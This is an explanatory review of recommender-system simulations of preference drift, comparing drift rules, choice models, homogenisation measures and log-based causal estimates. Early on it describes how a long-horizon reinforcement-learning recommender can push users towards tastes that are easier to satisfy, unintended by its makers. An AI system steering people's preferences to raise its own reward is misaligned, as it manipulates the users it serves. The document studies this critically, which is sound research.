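# Do simulations of preference drift in recommender systems predict what happens on real platforms?

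## What is simulated preference drift, and what would show that it is real?

A recommender system is software that chooses which few items to show a person from a catalogue too large to look through. Recommenders select the posts in social media feeds, the next video on YouTube and the product suggestions in online shops. *Synthetic Data-Based Simulators for Recommender Systems* (Stavinova, Grigorievskiy and colleagues, 2022) describes a typical recommender as using data about the items, the users, and how users responded to earlier items.

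A recommender learns from how people respond to what it shows them, so each can influence the other. Preference drift is a change over time in what a user values. Part of it is natural drift, which would have happened without the recommender, as when people get bored, have children, or take up running. The rest is induced drift, which the recommender causes. Few researchers can follow induced drift over thousands of interactions on a live platform, so many use simulated users instead. A simulated user is a program that stands in for a person, with stated rules for choosing items and for changing its preferences. Simulated preference drift is the change in those preferences over many rounds with a recommender.

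Much of the worry concerns how far ahead the recommender optimises. A myopic recommender optimises only the immediate response to each recommendation, while a long-horizon recommender optimises total engagement over many future interactions. Long-horizon recommenders are usually trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and shifts towards those that bring more total reward. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) explains that some preferences are easier to satisfy than others, because the catalogue holds more for them or because people with strong tastes engage more. Suppose a few weeks of duller recommendations would turn a casual viewer into a devoted follower of a well-stocked genre. A myopic recommender would avoid those weeks, but a long-horizon one would favour them whenever the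 later viewing more than made up for the lost engagement, even if nobody at the company intended it.

In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, the myopic and long-horizon recommenders pushed users towards the same tastes, but the myopic one did so less strongly.

### The simulation loop

The usual simulation repeats a cycle. The recommender uses the user's history to produce a slate, or list of items, and the simulated user picks one. The program then updates the user's preferences, adds the choice to the training data and retrains the recommender.

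*Measuring Recommender System Effects with Simulated Users* (Yao, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) gives notation for the recommending and choosing steps. At time t the slate is s(t) = R(history), where R is the recommender. The user's choice c(t) and rating r(t) are then random draws, given the slate, from a user model U, which contains all the contentious assumptions.

One part of U is the choice model, the rule that turns preferences and a slate into a probability of choosing each item. In a common one, the conditional logit, that probability is proportional to exp(β × the item's value to the user). The parameter β sets how consistently the user picks what they value most. When β is zero the choice is random, and when it is high the user nearly always picks their favourite. A user choosing between a cooking video they value at 1.0 and a football video they value at 0.5 picks cooking 62% of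 the time with β = 1 and 88% of the time with β = 4.

The other part is the drift rule, the formula for how preferences change after an interaction. *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* (Dean, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes rules in the literature that pull preferences towards the recommended content, rules that push them away from it, and rules that make users tire of content they have seen too much of.

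Simulations also differ in how they retrain the recommender. Yao and colleagues hold its main parameters fixed during a run and update only its summary of the user because, they say, commercial systems very rarely refit all their parameters after each click. In *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026), language models simulate the users, and the recommender retrains on all their feedback before each new cycle.

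Some simulations never update the user's preferences. They still contain a feedback loop, because the recommender keeps revising its estimate of each user from data that its own recommendations helped to produce. Dean and colleagues set these models aside because the users in them don't change. A chart of "user profiles" growing narrower in such a model shows a change in the recommender's estimates, which is easy to mistake for a change in the users.

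### Exposure, choices, preferences and attitudes

Exposure is what the system shows a user, whether or not the user picks it. Choices are how the user responds, such as by clicking, buying or watching. Preferences are what the user values, and attitudes are opinions and feelings about things outside the feed, such as a political party. If a feed shows someone twice as many football videos, they will probably watch more football, but they may not like the sport any more than before or change their opinion about public money for stadiums.

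Nobody observes preferences directly. A platform can record what users are shown and what they choose, and researchers can survey users about their attitudes, though their answers may be inaccurate. Carroll and colleagues tested their method on simulated users because real interactions never reveal the true preferences needed to check an estimate. *RecSim NG* (2021), which describes a toolkit for building such simulations, treats many user properties as latent, meaning hidden from the recommender.

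A toy model from Dean and colleagues shows how a hidden state can matter. A viewer's attention span after each video equals half its previous value plus the video's quality, and watch time equals quality times attention. If quality stays at 1, attention and watch time both settle at 2. If quality then falls to 0.5, watch time drops at once to 1, then declines toward 0.5 over the following videos as attention falls. An experimenter who stopped after one video would measure only the first drop.

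In that example, anyone who knew the formula could calculate attention from watch time, but with real people the formula is itself a guess. If the user who picked cooking 62% of the time now picks it 88% of the time, the gap in value between the two videos may have grown from 0.5 to 2, which would be a large preference drift. Or the gap may have stayed the same while β rose from 1 to 4, because the user learned to read thumbnails better. The logit formula contains only the product of the gap and β, so both explanations predict the same clicks, and collecting more clicks can't distinguish them. A reversal, with the same person now mostly picking football from the same pair, would be stronger evidence of drift, though even that might be a week's boredom with cooking. And if the slate has changed in the meantime, the choices can change without any drift.

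### What real platforms can supply

Evidence from real platforms comes in five main kinds, all of which leave preferences to inference.

Logs are a platform's own records of what users did and, in the better datasets, what they saw. They can cover millions of people, but they only record behavior under the recommender running at the time (the logging policy), so they don't show what users would have done without it. Yao and colleagues give the example of a food recommender whose users eat a lot of dessert. The recommendations may have encouraged this, or they may only reflect what the users already liked.

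An A/B test removes that ambiguity by randomly assigning users to two versions of a system and comparing the groups. Platforms run these tests constantly but rarely share the results. Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues (2024), in *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours*, point out that the choices of people in the treatment group also affect people in the control group. If a new ranking makes half of a town share angrier posts, the other half will see some of them, and the measured difference will understate the ranking's effect.

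Field experiments also use random assignment, but researchers design them to answer their own questions. The researchers change what participants see in ordinary use and often survey them before and after, so field experiments are the main source of causal evidence about attitudes.

In an audit, researchers record what a platform recommends to accounts they control. Many of these accounts are sock puppets, which are automated accounts that pose as users. Sock puppets have no tastes, so auditing with them can show where recommendations lead but not whether a person would follow them. Counterfactual bots partly address this limitation. Each bot replays a real user's viewing history and then chooses what to watch by a fixed rule, and researchers compare its choices with what the user went on to watch.

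Panels are groups of volunteers who let software, typically a browser extension, record their activity over weeks or months. The records show real choices, sometimes across several sites, but without random assignment it is hard to tell what caused those choices.

| Evidence | Exposure | Real users' choices | Attitudes | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logs | Sometimes | Yes | No | None built in |
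| A/B tests | Yes | Yes | Rarely | Random groups |
| Field experiments | Often | Often | Yes, by survey | Random groups |
| Audits | Yes | Only in replayed histories | No | Between scripted accounts |
| Panels | In part | Yes | If surveyed | None built in |

*The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) describes the tradeoff that leads researchers back to simulation. Platform policies and short observation windows limit controlled studies of real users. Simulations avoid both limits but rely on assumptions that may limit their external validity, the degree to which a result holds outside the setting that produced it.

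### Forecasting a system and demonstrating a mechanism

How much that drawback matters depends on what the simulation is for. *Simulation as Experiment* (Winecoff, Sun and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference with two examples from outside computing.

In the 1950s the US Army Corps of Engineers wanted to know whether damming San Francisco Bay would steady the region's water supply. Its engineers built a miniature of the Bay, with pumps to imitate the flow of water, and calibrated the flows against measurements from the Bay itself. They found that the dam would not help the supply and would do disastrous ecological damage downstream. The model's vertical scale was ten times its horizontal scale, so that water would run properly over the shallows, and the engineers added copper strips until the distorted model flowed as the real Bay did. The philosopher Michael Weisberg told Omnia,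 a University of Pennsylvania magazine, that nobody can say how good a model is without knowing what they want to do with it. These engineers needed the model to get the speed of the water right, but it didn't have to reproduce the conditions for swimmers.

In *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971), the economist Thomas Schelling described a simulation that can be run with coins on a sheet of paper and was not matched to any real city. He scattered 138 counters of two kinds over a board of 13 rows and 16 columns. If fewer than half of a counter's neighbours were of its own kind, it moved to the nearest vacant square where at least half were. At the start, counters of one kind had on average 53% like neighbours, and counters of the other kind had 46%. By the time no counter needed to move, the shares in one run had reached about 83% and 80%. Moving the counters in a different order changed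 the pattern a great deal but barely changed how segregated it was.

Schelling's board shows that a given set of individual rules is enough to generate a given large-scale pattern, which Epstein (1999) describes as the general contribution of agent-based models, simulations built up from many individual actors. Other rules might generate the same pattern. *The Schelling Model* (2012), an admiring online notebook entry, adds bluntly that the model has nothing to do with how racial segregation in America actually arose. Schelling had claimed less than this criticism suggests. He deliberately left out organised discrimination and economic sorting, allowed that individual choice might rank third behind them, and called a simpler version, with the counters in a line, "too abstract and artificial to be a motion picture" of real people choosing houses.

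Like Schelling's checkerboard model of segregation, many simulations of preference drift use hand-written rules for behavior and few or no measurements of the people those rules represent. This can be useful in a demonstration, because each realistic detail adds another possible cause of the result. For example, one test user designed by Yao and colleagues always accepts the top recommendation. Nobody behaves like that, but this test user shows where the recommender leads when the user contributes nothing. It would be useless for forecasting what people will watch next year.

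### Four claims of rising strength

"The simulation shows preference drift" can therefore mean several things, and they need different support.

The weakest claim about preference drift is that it can happen. A simulation alone can show that certain rules, combined with a certain recommender, produce drift. Carroll and colleagues say that they designed their environment so that a long-horizon recommender would act on its incentive to shift preferences, and that not every real setting will have that property. That design is fair for showing that drift is possible. Showing that drift can happen in people requires evidence that some people respond to exposure roughly as the drift rule assumes. An experiment could provide this evidence if randomly assigned exposure changed what people later chose from an identical slate.

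A stronger claim is that preferences drift in a particular direction, such as towards narrower or more extreme tastes. To support it, a simulation has to produce drift in the same direction when details of its design change. Winecoff and colleagues replicated a published simulation and reversed one of its conclusions by slightly changing how they measured similarity between users. On a real platform, a before-and-after comparison isn't enough, because it mixes drift caused by the recommender with natural drift, which would have happened anyway. Carroll and colleagues approximate natural drift by giving simulated users random recommendations, and in their environment those users drifted in the opposite direction from users of the trained recommenders. A study of a real platform needs a comparison group for the same purpose, and random assignment is the most reliable way to get one.

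A simulation that predicts the size of preference drift is more like an engineering model than like Schelling's. Preferences inside a simulation have arbitrary units, so the modeller has to translate them into something measurable, such as how often a user picks football from a fixed slate. The modeller then calibrates the simulator, which means setting its parameters so that its output matches observed data. Matching those data is weak evidence, because a flexible enough model can match almost any data. The simulator also has to predict the size of the drift correctly for people, or for a recommender, whose data were not used to set it up.

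The hardest claim to support is that drift of a given size takes a given time. Schelling's counters settle after some number of moves, but a move doesn't correspond to any number of years. A step in a recommender simulation may be one click or one retraining cycle, and converting steps into weeks requires data on how often people use the platform and how fast their tastes respond. Researchers then have to measure the same people repeatedly for about as long as the predicted drift should take, and preferably again after the recommender has changed back, to see whether any drift lasted. Without a stated time, a simulation is also very hard to refute, because if an experiment finds no drift after three months, a defender can always say that it would have appeared later.

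## Which assumptions about users produce the drift, and do simulations agree?

Suppose a video site shows someone a chess video every evening for a month. In a simulation, her taste for chess changes according to the published drift rule the modeller picks. Under one rule, it grows as long as she keeps clicking. Under another, it rises towards a ceiling, and under a third, it rises, collapses and may recover. Several well-known simulations of filter bubbles, in which recommendations narrow to a person's existing tastes, keep her taste fixed.

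### Rules that change the user

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) uses the rule with no ceiling. A user's interest in an item is μ, which can be any positive or negative number. When the system shows her the item, she clicks on it with probability 1/(1 + exp(−μ)), so an interest of zero gives a 50% chance. μ rises by a small amount δ if she clicks and falls by δ if she ignores the item. The simulation draws each item's δ at random between −0.01 and 0.01, without fitting it to data. For an item with δ = 0.01, a hundred clicks in a row would raise the click probability from 50% to 73%.

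Averaged over clicking and not clicking, each showing changes μ by δ × tanh(μ/2). When δ is positive, this pushes interest away from zero, so slight liking tends to grow and slight dislike tends to deepen, both without limit. The recommender then affects only how fast this happens. Jiang and colleagues simulated 5,000 steps with 100 items, showing five at a time. The recommenders that learned from clicks soon narrowed the user's strongest interests to five items. Random recommendations also drove interests to extremes, but much more slowly. Adding new items at a steady rate could prevent this, because the system then never had to keep showing the same ones.

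This result is very close to an assumption. The same formula pulls interest back towards zero when δ is negative, so the paper's statement that interest in every item goes to infinity can hold only for the half of the items with a positive δ. Its appendix analyses a simpler rule, μ ← (1 + k)μ + b, which is just as sensitive to k. Interest explodes if k is above zero, but if k is between −2 and 0, it settles at −b/k however often the system shows the item.

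Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, object that unlimited interest in one type of content is implausible. Jiang and colleagues have a partial answer, since their theorems also cover interest confined to a finite range, where runaway drift means that interest approaches the edge of the range. Curmei and colleagues also object more broadly that modellers often write down a drift rule without saying which psychological effect it represents. They offer three rules that each represent a specific effect. In each rule, the user's preferences form a vector π, a list of numbers with one entry for each feature of the content, and each item has a vector v of the same length. The user's rating of an item is the dot product of π and v (multiply matching entries and add up the results) plus some noise.

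*Mere exposure* is the tendency to like things more once they are familiar. The rule π ← π + γ(v − π) moves the user, π, a fixed fraction γ of the way towards whatever the system shows, v. In one experiment the paper cites, people rated the proportions of invented products, and each extra exposure raised the rating by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. When the display drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was, the gain fell to 0.03.

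*Operant conditioning* is the tendency to repeat what has turned out well. Here the user compares each item with a weighted average of her recent ratings. Her preferences move towards the item if it is better than that average and towards its opposite if it is worse, and they move further the larger the difference.

*Hedonic adaptation* is the tendency of satisfaction to return to its usual level. The rule is π ← π + γ(b − π), where b is the user's fixed baseline, and it doesn't include the recommended item.

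Curmei and colleagues find that under mere exposure, ratings stay fairly steady even when the content changes, because the user's taste changes with it, whereas under operant conditioning ratings swing. For example, suppose the recommender always serves what it expects a user to rate highest. The first chess videos exceed her low expectations, so she warms to chess. Her expectations then catch up, and one slightly dull video disappoints her. That lowers her next rating while her expectations are still high, so the next video disappoints her more, until she has hardly any interest in anything. Once her expectations have fallen far enough, another topic can start the cycle again.

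A platform could look for such swings in its logs, but Curmei and colleagues did not. They say they know of no such pattern in the psychology literature, so the swings may come from a fault in their formula.

*T-RECS* (Lucherini, Winecoff and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulation toolkit with optional preference drift. When drift is on, the vector representing a user's tastes rotates towards the item she chose. This changes the mix of her tastes but not their overall strength. If each choice closed a fifth of the remaining angle, choosing an item initially at right angles to her vector five times would rotate the vector by about 61 degrees.

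The rules also disagree about what an ignored item does. Mere exposure moves the user towards it, Jiang's rule with a positive δ moves her away, and rotation towards chosen items leaves her where she was. This matters because real users ignore most of what they see. In *Learning Choice Models for Simulating Users' Interactions with Recommender Systems*, Hazrati and Ricci analysed an online shop that displayed 12 recommendations at the foot of each product page. About 95% of the time, the customer clicked on none of them.

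### What the constant does

Each of these rules contains a constant that sets how far one interaction moves the user. Bi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Proactive Recommendation with Iterative Preference Guidance*, make its role easy to see. Their recommender tries to steer users towards a chosen target item, and they tested it on simulated users who change after each click by the rule

u ← γu + (1 − γ)e

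where u is the user's vector and e is the item's. This is the mere-exposure formula with the constant turned round, so that γ is now the share of the old taste that survives, and only clicks count.

Suppose a user who cares only about cooking has the vector u = (1, 0), and a football video has the vector e = (0, 1). The two vectors are at 90 degrees, so she places no value on football. With γ = 0.8, one click on the video moves her vector to (0.8, 0.2). Rescaling this to length 1 gives (0.97, 0.24), a turn of 14 degrees. Four more clicks on football videos, with rescaling after each, bring the total turn to 27, 38, 48 and then 56 degrees. Her value for football, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, rises from 0 to 0.83. With γ = 0.99, the same five clicks turn her vector about 3 degrees and raise the value to 0.05.

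| γ | Turn after five clicks | Clicks needed to pass 45 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 56° | 4 |
| 0.9 | 30° | 9 |
| 0.99 | 3° | 88 |

At 45 degrees, she likes football as much as cooking. If she clicks on twenty football videos a day, she reaches that point on the first day when γ is 0.8 and on the fifth day when γ is 0.99.

Bi and colleagues set γ to 0.8 for every user. They cite earlier papers for the form of the rule but give no source for the number. Curmei and colleagues, who wrote one of those papers, use a strength equivalent to γ = 0.9 in their illustrations of mere exposure. They warn that their models need empirical validation before being used to represent interactions on a real system.

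Smaller modelling choices also affect how far the user's tastes move. The example rescales her vector after every click, but Bi and colleagues mention rescaling only with a separate boredom rule, which cuts her taste for a category by a fifth if at least five of her last ten clicks were in it. Without rescaling after every click, the five football clicks turn her vector 64 degrees instead of 56. The example also assumes that she clicks on the videos. In their simulator, she is less than 50% likely to click on a video so far from her tastes, and repeated clicks on the same item make the next one less likely.

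In an appendix, Bi and colleagues reran their test with other values of γ. After five rounds, their method had raised users' interest in the target by about 0.09 with γ = 0.8, 0.13 with γ = 0.7 and 0.17 with γ = 0.6. So a modest change in γ, which is unmeasured, roughly doubled the drift. Random recommendations had almost no effect, but whether interest rose or fell still depended on γ. After twenty rounds, average interest in the target had risen by 0.009 with γ = 0.8 and fallen by 0.011 with γ = 0.6.

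A single constant γ for everybody would be doubtful even if somebody had measured it. In the product experiment, drawing attention to how unfamiliar the product was cut the effect of an exposure to less than a sixth of its size. A feed mixes background songs with videos that people deliberately seek out, and the experiment gives no reason to think one γ would fit both.

### Users whose tastes never move

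Some of the most cited simulations in this field contain no preference drift. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, give each simulated user a fixed value for each item. The user knows most of that value in advance, 98% on average. At each step she picks the item with the highest score, where

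score = (position in the list)^−0.8 × known value

She therefore picks the tenth item in the list only if it is worth more than six times as much to her as the first, and she never picks the same item twice.

Chaney and colleagues simulated communities of 100 users and introduced ten new items at each step. To measure homogenisation, they paired users and calculated each pair's Jaccard index, which is the number of items both have chosen divided by the number at least one has chosen. If two people have each watched ten videos and share five, their index is 5/15, or 0.33. They compared the other recommenders with an ideal one that knows every user's true values. When the other recommenders trained only once, users' choices became slightly more alike than under the ideal one and then returned to its level. When the recommenders retrained at every step on choices they had helped to produce,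 all but the random one kept making users' choices more alike, without making users any better off.

Since the values are fixed, only behavior changes. Chaney and colleagues make the same point and add that recommenders may not change underlying preferences, especially over short periods.

*Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues, 2020) started with a million real ratings by 6,040 users of MovieLens, a research site where people rate films. In each of 20 rounds, three recommenders suggested films, simulated users accepted some of them, and the program added the accepted films to the users' profiles for the next round of training. The chance of accepting a film was proportional to exp(α × rank), with α below zero, so it depended only on the film's place in the list and not on the user's tastes.

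Popularity bias then compounds from round to round. Suppose the profiles hold D ratings, each round adds K more, and the recommended films are more popular than the average film in the profiles by an amount θ. The average popularity in the profiles rises by Kθ/(D + K), and the next recommender is trained on these updated profiles. If each user adds one film to the original million ratings, the average rises by about 0.6% of θ in one round. The derivation assumes the popularity bias it is meant to propagate, because it takes θ to be positive in every round.

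Over the 20 rounds, users' profiles moved further and further from their original mix of genres. Women supplied about a quarter of the ratings, and their profiles moved more than men's did, towards a population average that men's ratings dominated. Under the heading "Shifting users' taste representation", the paper states that the system's picture of users' preferences changed, not the preferences themselves.

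Users' choices can also narrow because the catalogue narrows. Lucherini and colleagues extended Chaney's simulation by adding creators who make more of whatever users have just picked. Each creator's output became less varied, even when the recommendations were random.

### Four meanings of homogenisation

*Deconstructing the Filter Bubble* (2019) seems to reach the opposite conclusion, that recommendations keep people out of filter bubbles. Its users are unsure how much they will enjoy unfamiliar items, and what they consume changes their beliefs about other items. Without recommendations, they consume an increasingly narrow part of the catalogue, especially if they dislike risk. Recommendations give them information about the rest, so each user explores more widely, but users also become more like one another.

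Winecoff and colleagues compared this simulation with those by Jiang, Chaney and Mansoury and their colleagues. The four studies measured different things, which makes it hard to attribute their disagreement to the user models, as Winecoff and colleagues say a casual reader might. Two of the simulations include some bias in how users form preferences or beliefs, and the researchers who built them traced filter bubbles to the users. Those who built the other two included no such bias and traced filter bubbles to the feedback loop.

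| Simulation | What counts as homogenisation |
|---|---|
| Chaney and colleagues | More overlap between the items that two paired users have chosen |
| *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble* | Less distance between the items that one user picks at successive steps |
| Jiang and colleagues | Change in one user's interests since the start |
| Mansoury and colleagues | Change in one user's recorded mix of genres, and a smaller gap between men's mix and women's |

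Two of these measures can move in opposite directions because a recommender can make each user's history more varied while making different users' histories more alike. For example, it might persuade a jazz fan and a metal fan to try the same dozen pop albums. *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble* also reports overlap between users, and its result on that measure agrees with Chaney's, so part of the disagreement comes from the studies using different measures. Only Jiang's measure tracks changes in what a simulated user values.

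A varied history can even be a sign of strong drift. Curmei and colleagues built a recommender that offers only items in the direction its estimate of the user's taste has just moved. For users who follow the mere-exposure rule, it beat a standard recommender on both engagement and variety. It did this by steadily moving users' tastes around the space of possible tastes, which neither measure penalizes.

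Measurement choices also matter within a single simulation. Winecoff and colleagues needed months of trial and error to rebuild Chaney's model, even though they call its published description highly detailed. Chaney and colleagues had paired each user with the person the recommender currently rated most similar, so the pairs changed whenever it retrained. Winecoff and colleagues at first assumed that the pairs came from users' true preferences, which never change, a difference of one line of code out of hundreds.

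With the original pairing, every recommender made users' behavior more alike than the ideal recommender did. Pairing users by their true preferences reversed this for two of the main recommenders, matrix factorisation (which infers hidden features of users and items from past choices) and content filtering (which matches users to item attributes). The ideal recommender now made users' behavior far more alike than random recommendations did.

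The reversal makes sense because an ideal recommender should give people with the same true tastes much the same list, which sets a high standard for overlap among such pairs. The original method instead selects pairs that the recommender rates as similar, and it is likely to give them similar lists whether or not their tastes are alike. Winecoff and colleagues consider both ways of choosing pairs reasonable for measuring whether similar users end up with the same items.

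The original paper's claim about each user and her nearest neighbour depends on how users are paired, but its claim about the population as a whole still has support. Chaney and colleagues also paired users at random, and every recommender except the random one still made their behavior more alike than the ideal one did. In the T-RECS paper, the same four replicators kept Chaney's pairing and got results qualitatively similar to the original.

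*The Diversity Paradox revisited* gets opposite answers about diversity from a single model. Its simulated shoppers and music listeners pick from the recommender's list with probability η and otherwise choose for themselves. At the end of the simulation, users with a higher η could have more varied histories, which suggests that recommendations broaden taste. But with η held fixed, individual diversity fell over time for every recommender and in both datasets. Both results can be true, for example if a heavy user of recommendations goes from ten categories to eight while a light user goes from seven to six.

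The second comparison is closer to what people mean by drift. But when these users choose for themselves, 40% of the items they consider are the ones they have picked most often, and another 40% are the most popular overall. These habits could narrow a user's history even without a recommender, so the fall over time doesn't measure induced drift.

### One choice model for everybody

Most of these simulations give all users the same choice model. Ungruh, Bellogín and Pera (2025), in *From Monolith to Mosaic*, tested how well this assumption works. They took 2,461 MovieLens users with ratings throughout 2008 to 2010, trained five recommenders on the first year, and simulated the next two years in 24 rounds of 30 days. They repeated the simulation with 14 settings of the choice model. Some simulated users took the top two recommendations, some picked two at random or the two most popular, and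 others favoured higher positions more or less steeply. They then compared each user's simulated history with what that person went on to rate.

No single setting worked best for most users. The most successful one, a steep preference for the top of the list, gave the closest match in genres for at most 26% of users with any recommender. The researchers then gave each user the setting that had worked best for them with one recommender and tested this mixture with the other four. With three of those four, the mixture gave a closer average match than any single setting. The largest gain was from 0.873 to 0.878, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

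That gain is small and may overstate the mixture's advantage, because the researchers chose each person's setting using the same two years of ratings that they then used to score it. Scores also tend to be high because the real and simulated profiles both include everything the person had rated before the simulation began. One setting reached 0.864 with random recommendations. Still, a simulator that uses one rule for all its users can look respectable on average while misdescribing most of them.

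The test also showed that two kinds of accuracy can conflict. The setting that most often got a film exactly right did so in only about 4% of the 30-day rounds. With the same recommender, that setting gave the worst genre match for 41% of users, a larger share than any other setting.

Hazrati and Ricci found a similar conflict in the shop's data, which were especially useful because they recorded the recommendations customers saw as well as their clicks. They fitted two choice models to the early part of the log and simulated the later choices. One was a logit model, and the other was CatBoost, which combines many small decision trees and scores each recommended product separately. CatBoost better predicted what a given customer would click on, though neither model was very accurate. The logit model more closely reproduced the overall pattern of clicks, including how concentrated they were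 on popular products and how much of the catalogue received any.

So the best choice model depends on the claim being tested. The logit model might work well for simulating how attention spreads across a catalogue, but preference drift happens to individuals, and errors in modelling their choices also distort their simulated tastes. Under the rule that Bi and colleagues use, each click shifts the user's tastes, so a model that makes her choose from the top of the list too often also moves her tastes too far towards whatever the recommender puts there. Neither of these studies gave its users a drift rule, so neither shows how large the error in tastes would be.

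### How much the arbitrary numbers matter

Modellers can reasonably answer much of this criticism by saying that a simulation can demonstrate a mechanism without resembling real people, as Schelling's checkerboard model of segregation does. Yao and colleagues argue that modelling users realistically is at least as hard as building a good recommender. Even Winecoff and colleagues, despite their criticism, don't ask for more realism.

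Some of the findings above hold when the parameters change. With any γ between 0 and 1, clicking on football increases the user's preference for football. The five recommendation methods that Bi and colleagues compared ranked in the same order after five rounds for all three values of γ, although the amount of drift differed. Chaney and colleagues say that their results held when they changed how strongly users favour the top of the list. In each case the mechanism seems sound, but the size of the simulated effect should not be read as a forecast.

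This defence is weaker when two forces act on the same user. Suppose mere exposure pulls her towards a constantly recommended item with strength 0.1, while hedonic adaptation pulls her back to her baseline with strength 0.01. Curmei and colleagues use both values in their simulations. She settles where the two pulls are equal, which is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.01), or 91%, of the way from her baseline to the item. If the strengths are swapped, she settles only 9% of the way. The constants therefore determine where she ends up as well as how fast she gets there, and a simulation that leaves out the pull back to baseline in effect sets its strength to zero.

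Varying a constant also doesn't test the form of the rule. No value of γ will make a mere-exposure user lose interest in an item because the system keeps showing it, and under pure hedonic adaptation, recommendations have no effect. Carroll and colleagues used another rule, in which users adopt the preferences they expect will be easier to satisfy. Curmei and colleagues point out that Carroll's paper doesn't discuss whether people using recommender systems behave like that.

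An experiment with ignored items would be a good first step in choosing between the rules. A platform could add rarely clicked chess thumbnails to the feeds of a random half of its users, then offer everyone the same slate some weeks later. If mere exposure is right, the users shown the thumbnails should pick chess more often than the others. Jiang's rule, with a positive δ, predicts that they will pick it less often, and a rule that responds only to chosen items predicts almost no difference.

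## Can preference drift be measured from logged platform data?

Testing drift rules experimentally requires a platform's cooperation, whereas logs are already abundant. But logs record how people responded to lists that a recommender had already tailored to them, not what they valued.

Suppose that in January 20% of a woman's clicks are on football videos and 80% are on cooking videos, and that by June the split is even. Carroll and colleagues use a version of the logit choice model in which the chance of picking a type of item also grows in proportion to its share of the list. In this model, with β = 1, at least three histories produce exactly these clicks.

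| What happened | Football's share of the list, January to June | Football's value minus cooking's, January to June |
|---|---|---|
| Her taste changed | 50% to 50% | −1.39 to 0 |
| The list changed | 20% to 50% | 0 to 0 |
| Both changed, in opposite directions | 20% to 80% | 0 to −1.39 |

In the last row, she likes football less than before, but football's share of her clicks has more than doubled because football now makes up four-fifths of the list.

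A production recommender studied by Yao and colleagues shows how strongly the recommendation list can affect what users pick. They gave it simulated new users who each started with one random item and then picked at random from ten recommendations. The starting items averaged around the 50th percentile of popularity. The users' first picks from the recommendations were about 34 percentile points more popular on average, and after 50 picks the average was at the 83rd percentile. A log of these accounts would seem to show people developing a preference for popular items, even though the simulated users had no preferences. With a recommender trained on MovieLens ratings, popularity jumped at first and then fell in almost every history, which could be mistaken for a growing interest in obscure films.

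Researchers sometimes treat changes in behavior as changes in preference without having the lists. *MEMOIR* (Bae, 2026) measured how much the mix of categories in people's Amazon reviews differed from one month to the next. On a scale from 0 (the same mix) to 1 (no overlap), the average was 0.795, which Bae describes as pervasive drift. Most of that could be chance. A shopper with fixed tastes would average 0.9 if they reviewed one item a month and it was equally likely to come from any of ten categories.

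### Separating cause from coincidence

If the log includes the lists and the choice model is right, an analyst can tell the three histories apart. The cause of a real change in taste would still be unclear. The woman might like football more because of the videos, or because her daughter joined a team. In the second case, the recommender would soon respond to her clicks by showing her more football, so exposure and liking would rise together either way.

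*PUID* (2026) proposes a correction for hidden influences on both what users are shown and how they respond, such as their intentions, finances and demographics. Merkov, Rohde and colleagues (2025) argue in *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems* that this problem often remains even when a platform logs everything its recommender uses, because standard engineering practices leave some of the logged information out of the analysis. For example, a recommender might show more football on match days, when people also want more of it. A model of users' tastes that omits the match calendar would then attribute the extra clicks to the extra exposure.

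Some logs contain chance events that work almost like experiments. In *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data*, Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2015) studied nine months of Amazon browsing by 2.1 million people. About 30% of product page views came from clicks on recommendations, but someone who clicks on a recommended hat while looking at winter gloves might have searched for a hat anyway. They therefore looked for products whose direct traffic suddenly jumped while direct traffic to the products recommended beside them stayed flat. They divided the extra clicks on the recommendations by the extra visits to estimate a causal click rate.

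Suppose a page normally gets 100 visits a day and 20 clicks on a recommended product. If a surge of 1,000 extra visits brings only 50 extra clicks, the recommendation causes clicks on 5% of visits. It therefore accounts for 5 of the usual 20 clicks, and the other 15 would have happened without it. This holds only if traffic to the recommended product from other sources stays flat during the surge. When an author appears on television, interest may rise in all of the author's books, so extra clicks on the books recommended beside the new one may not be caused by the recommendation.

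Sharma and colleagues studied more than 4,000 products with such surges and estimated that at least 75% of recommendation clicks would probably have happened without the recommendations. They found this consistent with an experiment by Belluf and colleagues (2012), in which recommendations on a Latin American shopping site raised page views per user by only 5–9%.

These estimates concern traffic, and a user can find a hat through a recommendation without their taste in hats changing. But the estimates matter for simulations in which each click changes the user's tastes. If most clicks on recommendations would have happened without the recommender, much of the drift that follows from them would have happened too, and attributing all of it to the recommender would exaggerate its effect.

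Sinha, Gleich and Ramani are more optimistic about recovering hidden preferences. *Deconvolving Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* reports that, under certain assumptions, a single snapshot of ratings is enough to estimate what users would have preferred without the recommender's influence and to identify which rated items the system had recommended. If those assumptions hold, this could help correct a biased set of ratings, but a snapshot with no dates can't show whether anyone's preferences changed over time.

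### Learning the drift rule from a log

The simulations of Jiang, Bi, Curmei and their colleagues all start from a hand-written drift rule. Carroll and colleagues propose learning the rule from logged recommendation lists and users' choices instead. They still have to assume a model of how users choose, because they see little hope of inferring preferences from clicks without that or some other assumption.

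Their method trains a neural network to estimate a user's preferences at the next step from the lists the user has been shown and the choices they made. The network outputs a range of possible preferences, with a probability for each. The choice model combines this estimate with the next list to give each item a probability of being picked, and training adjusts the network to raise the probability of the item the user actually picked. The training data don't include users' true preferences, so the network learns to estimate the preferences that best explain users' choices under the assumed choice model.

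To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the program extends each history one step at a time. The network estimates the user's preferences, the new recommender supplies a list, and the program draws a simulated choice. The program then adds the list and the choice to the history and repeats these steps. The forecast is the average over many runs. Earlier recommendations may already have shaped the tastes of people in a log, so the paper also describes how to estimate their initial preferences from their later choices and start the forecast from those preferences.

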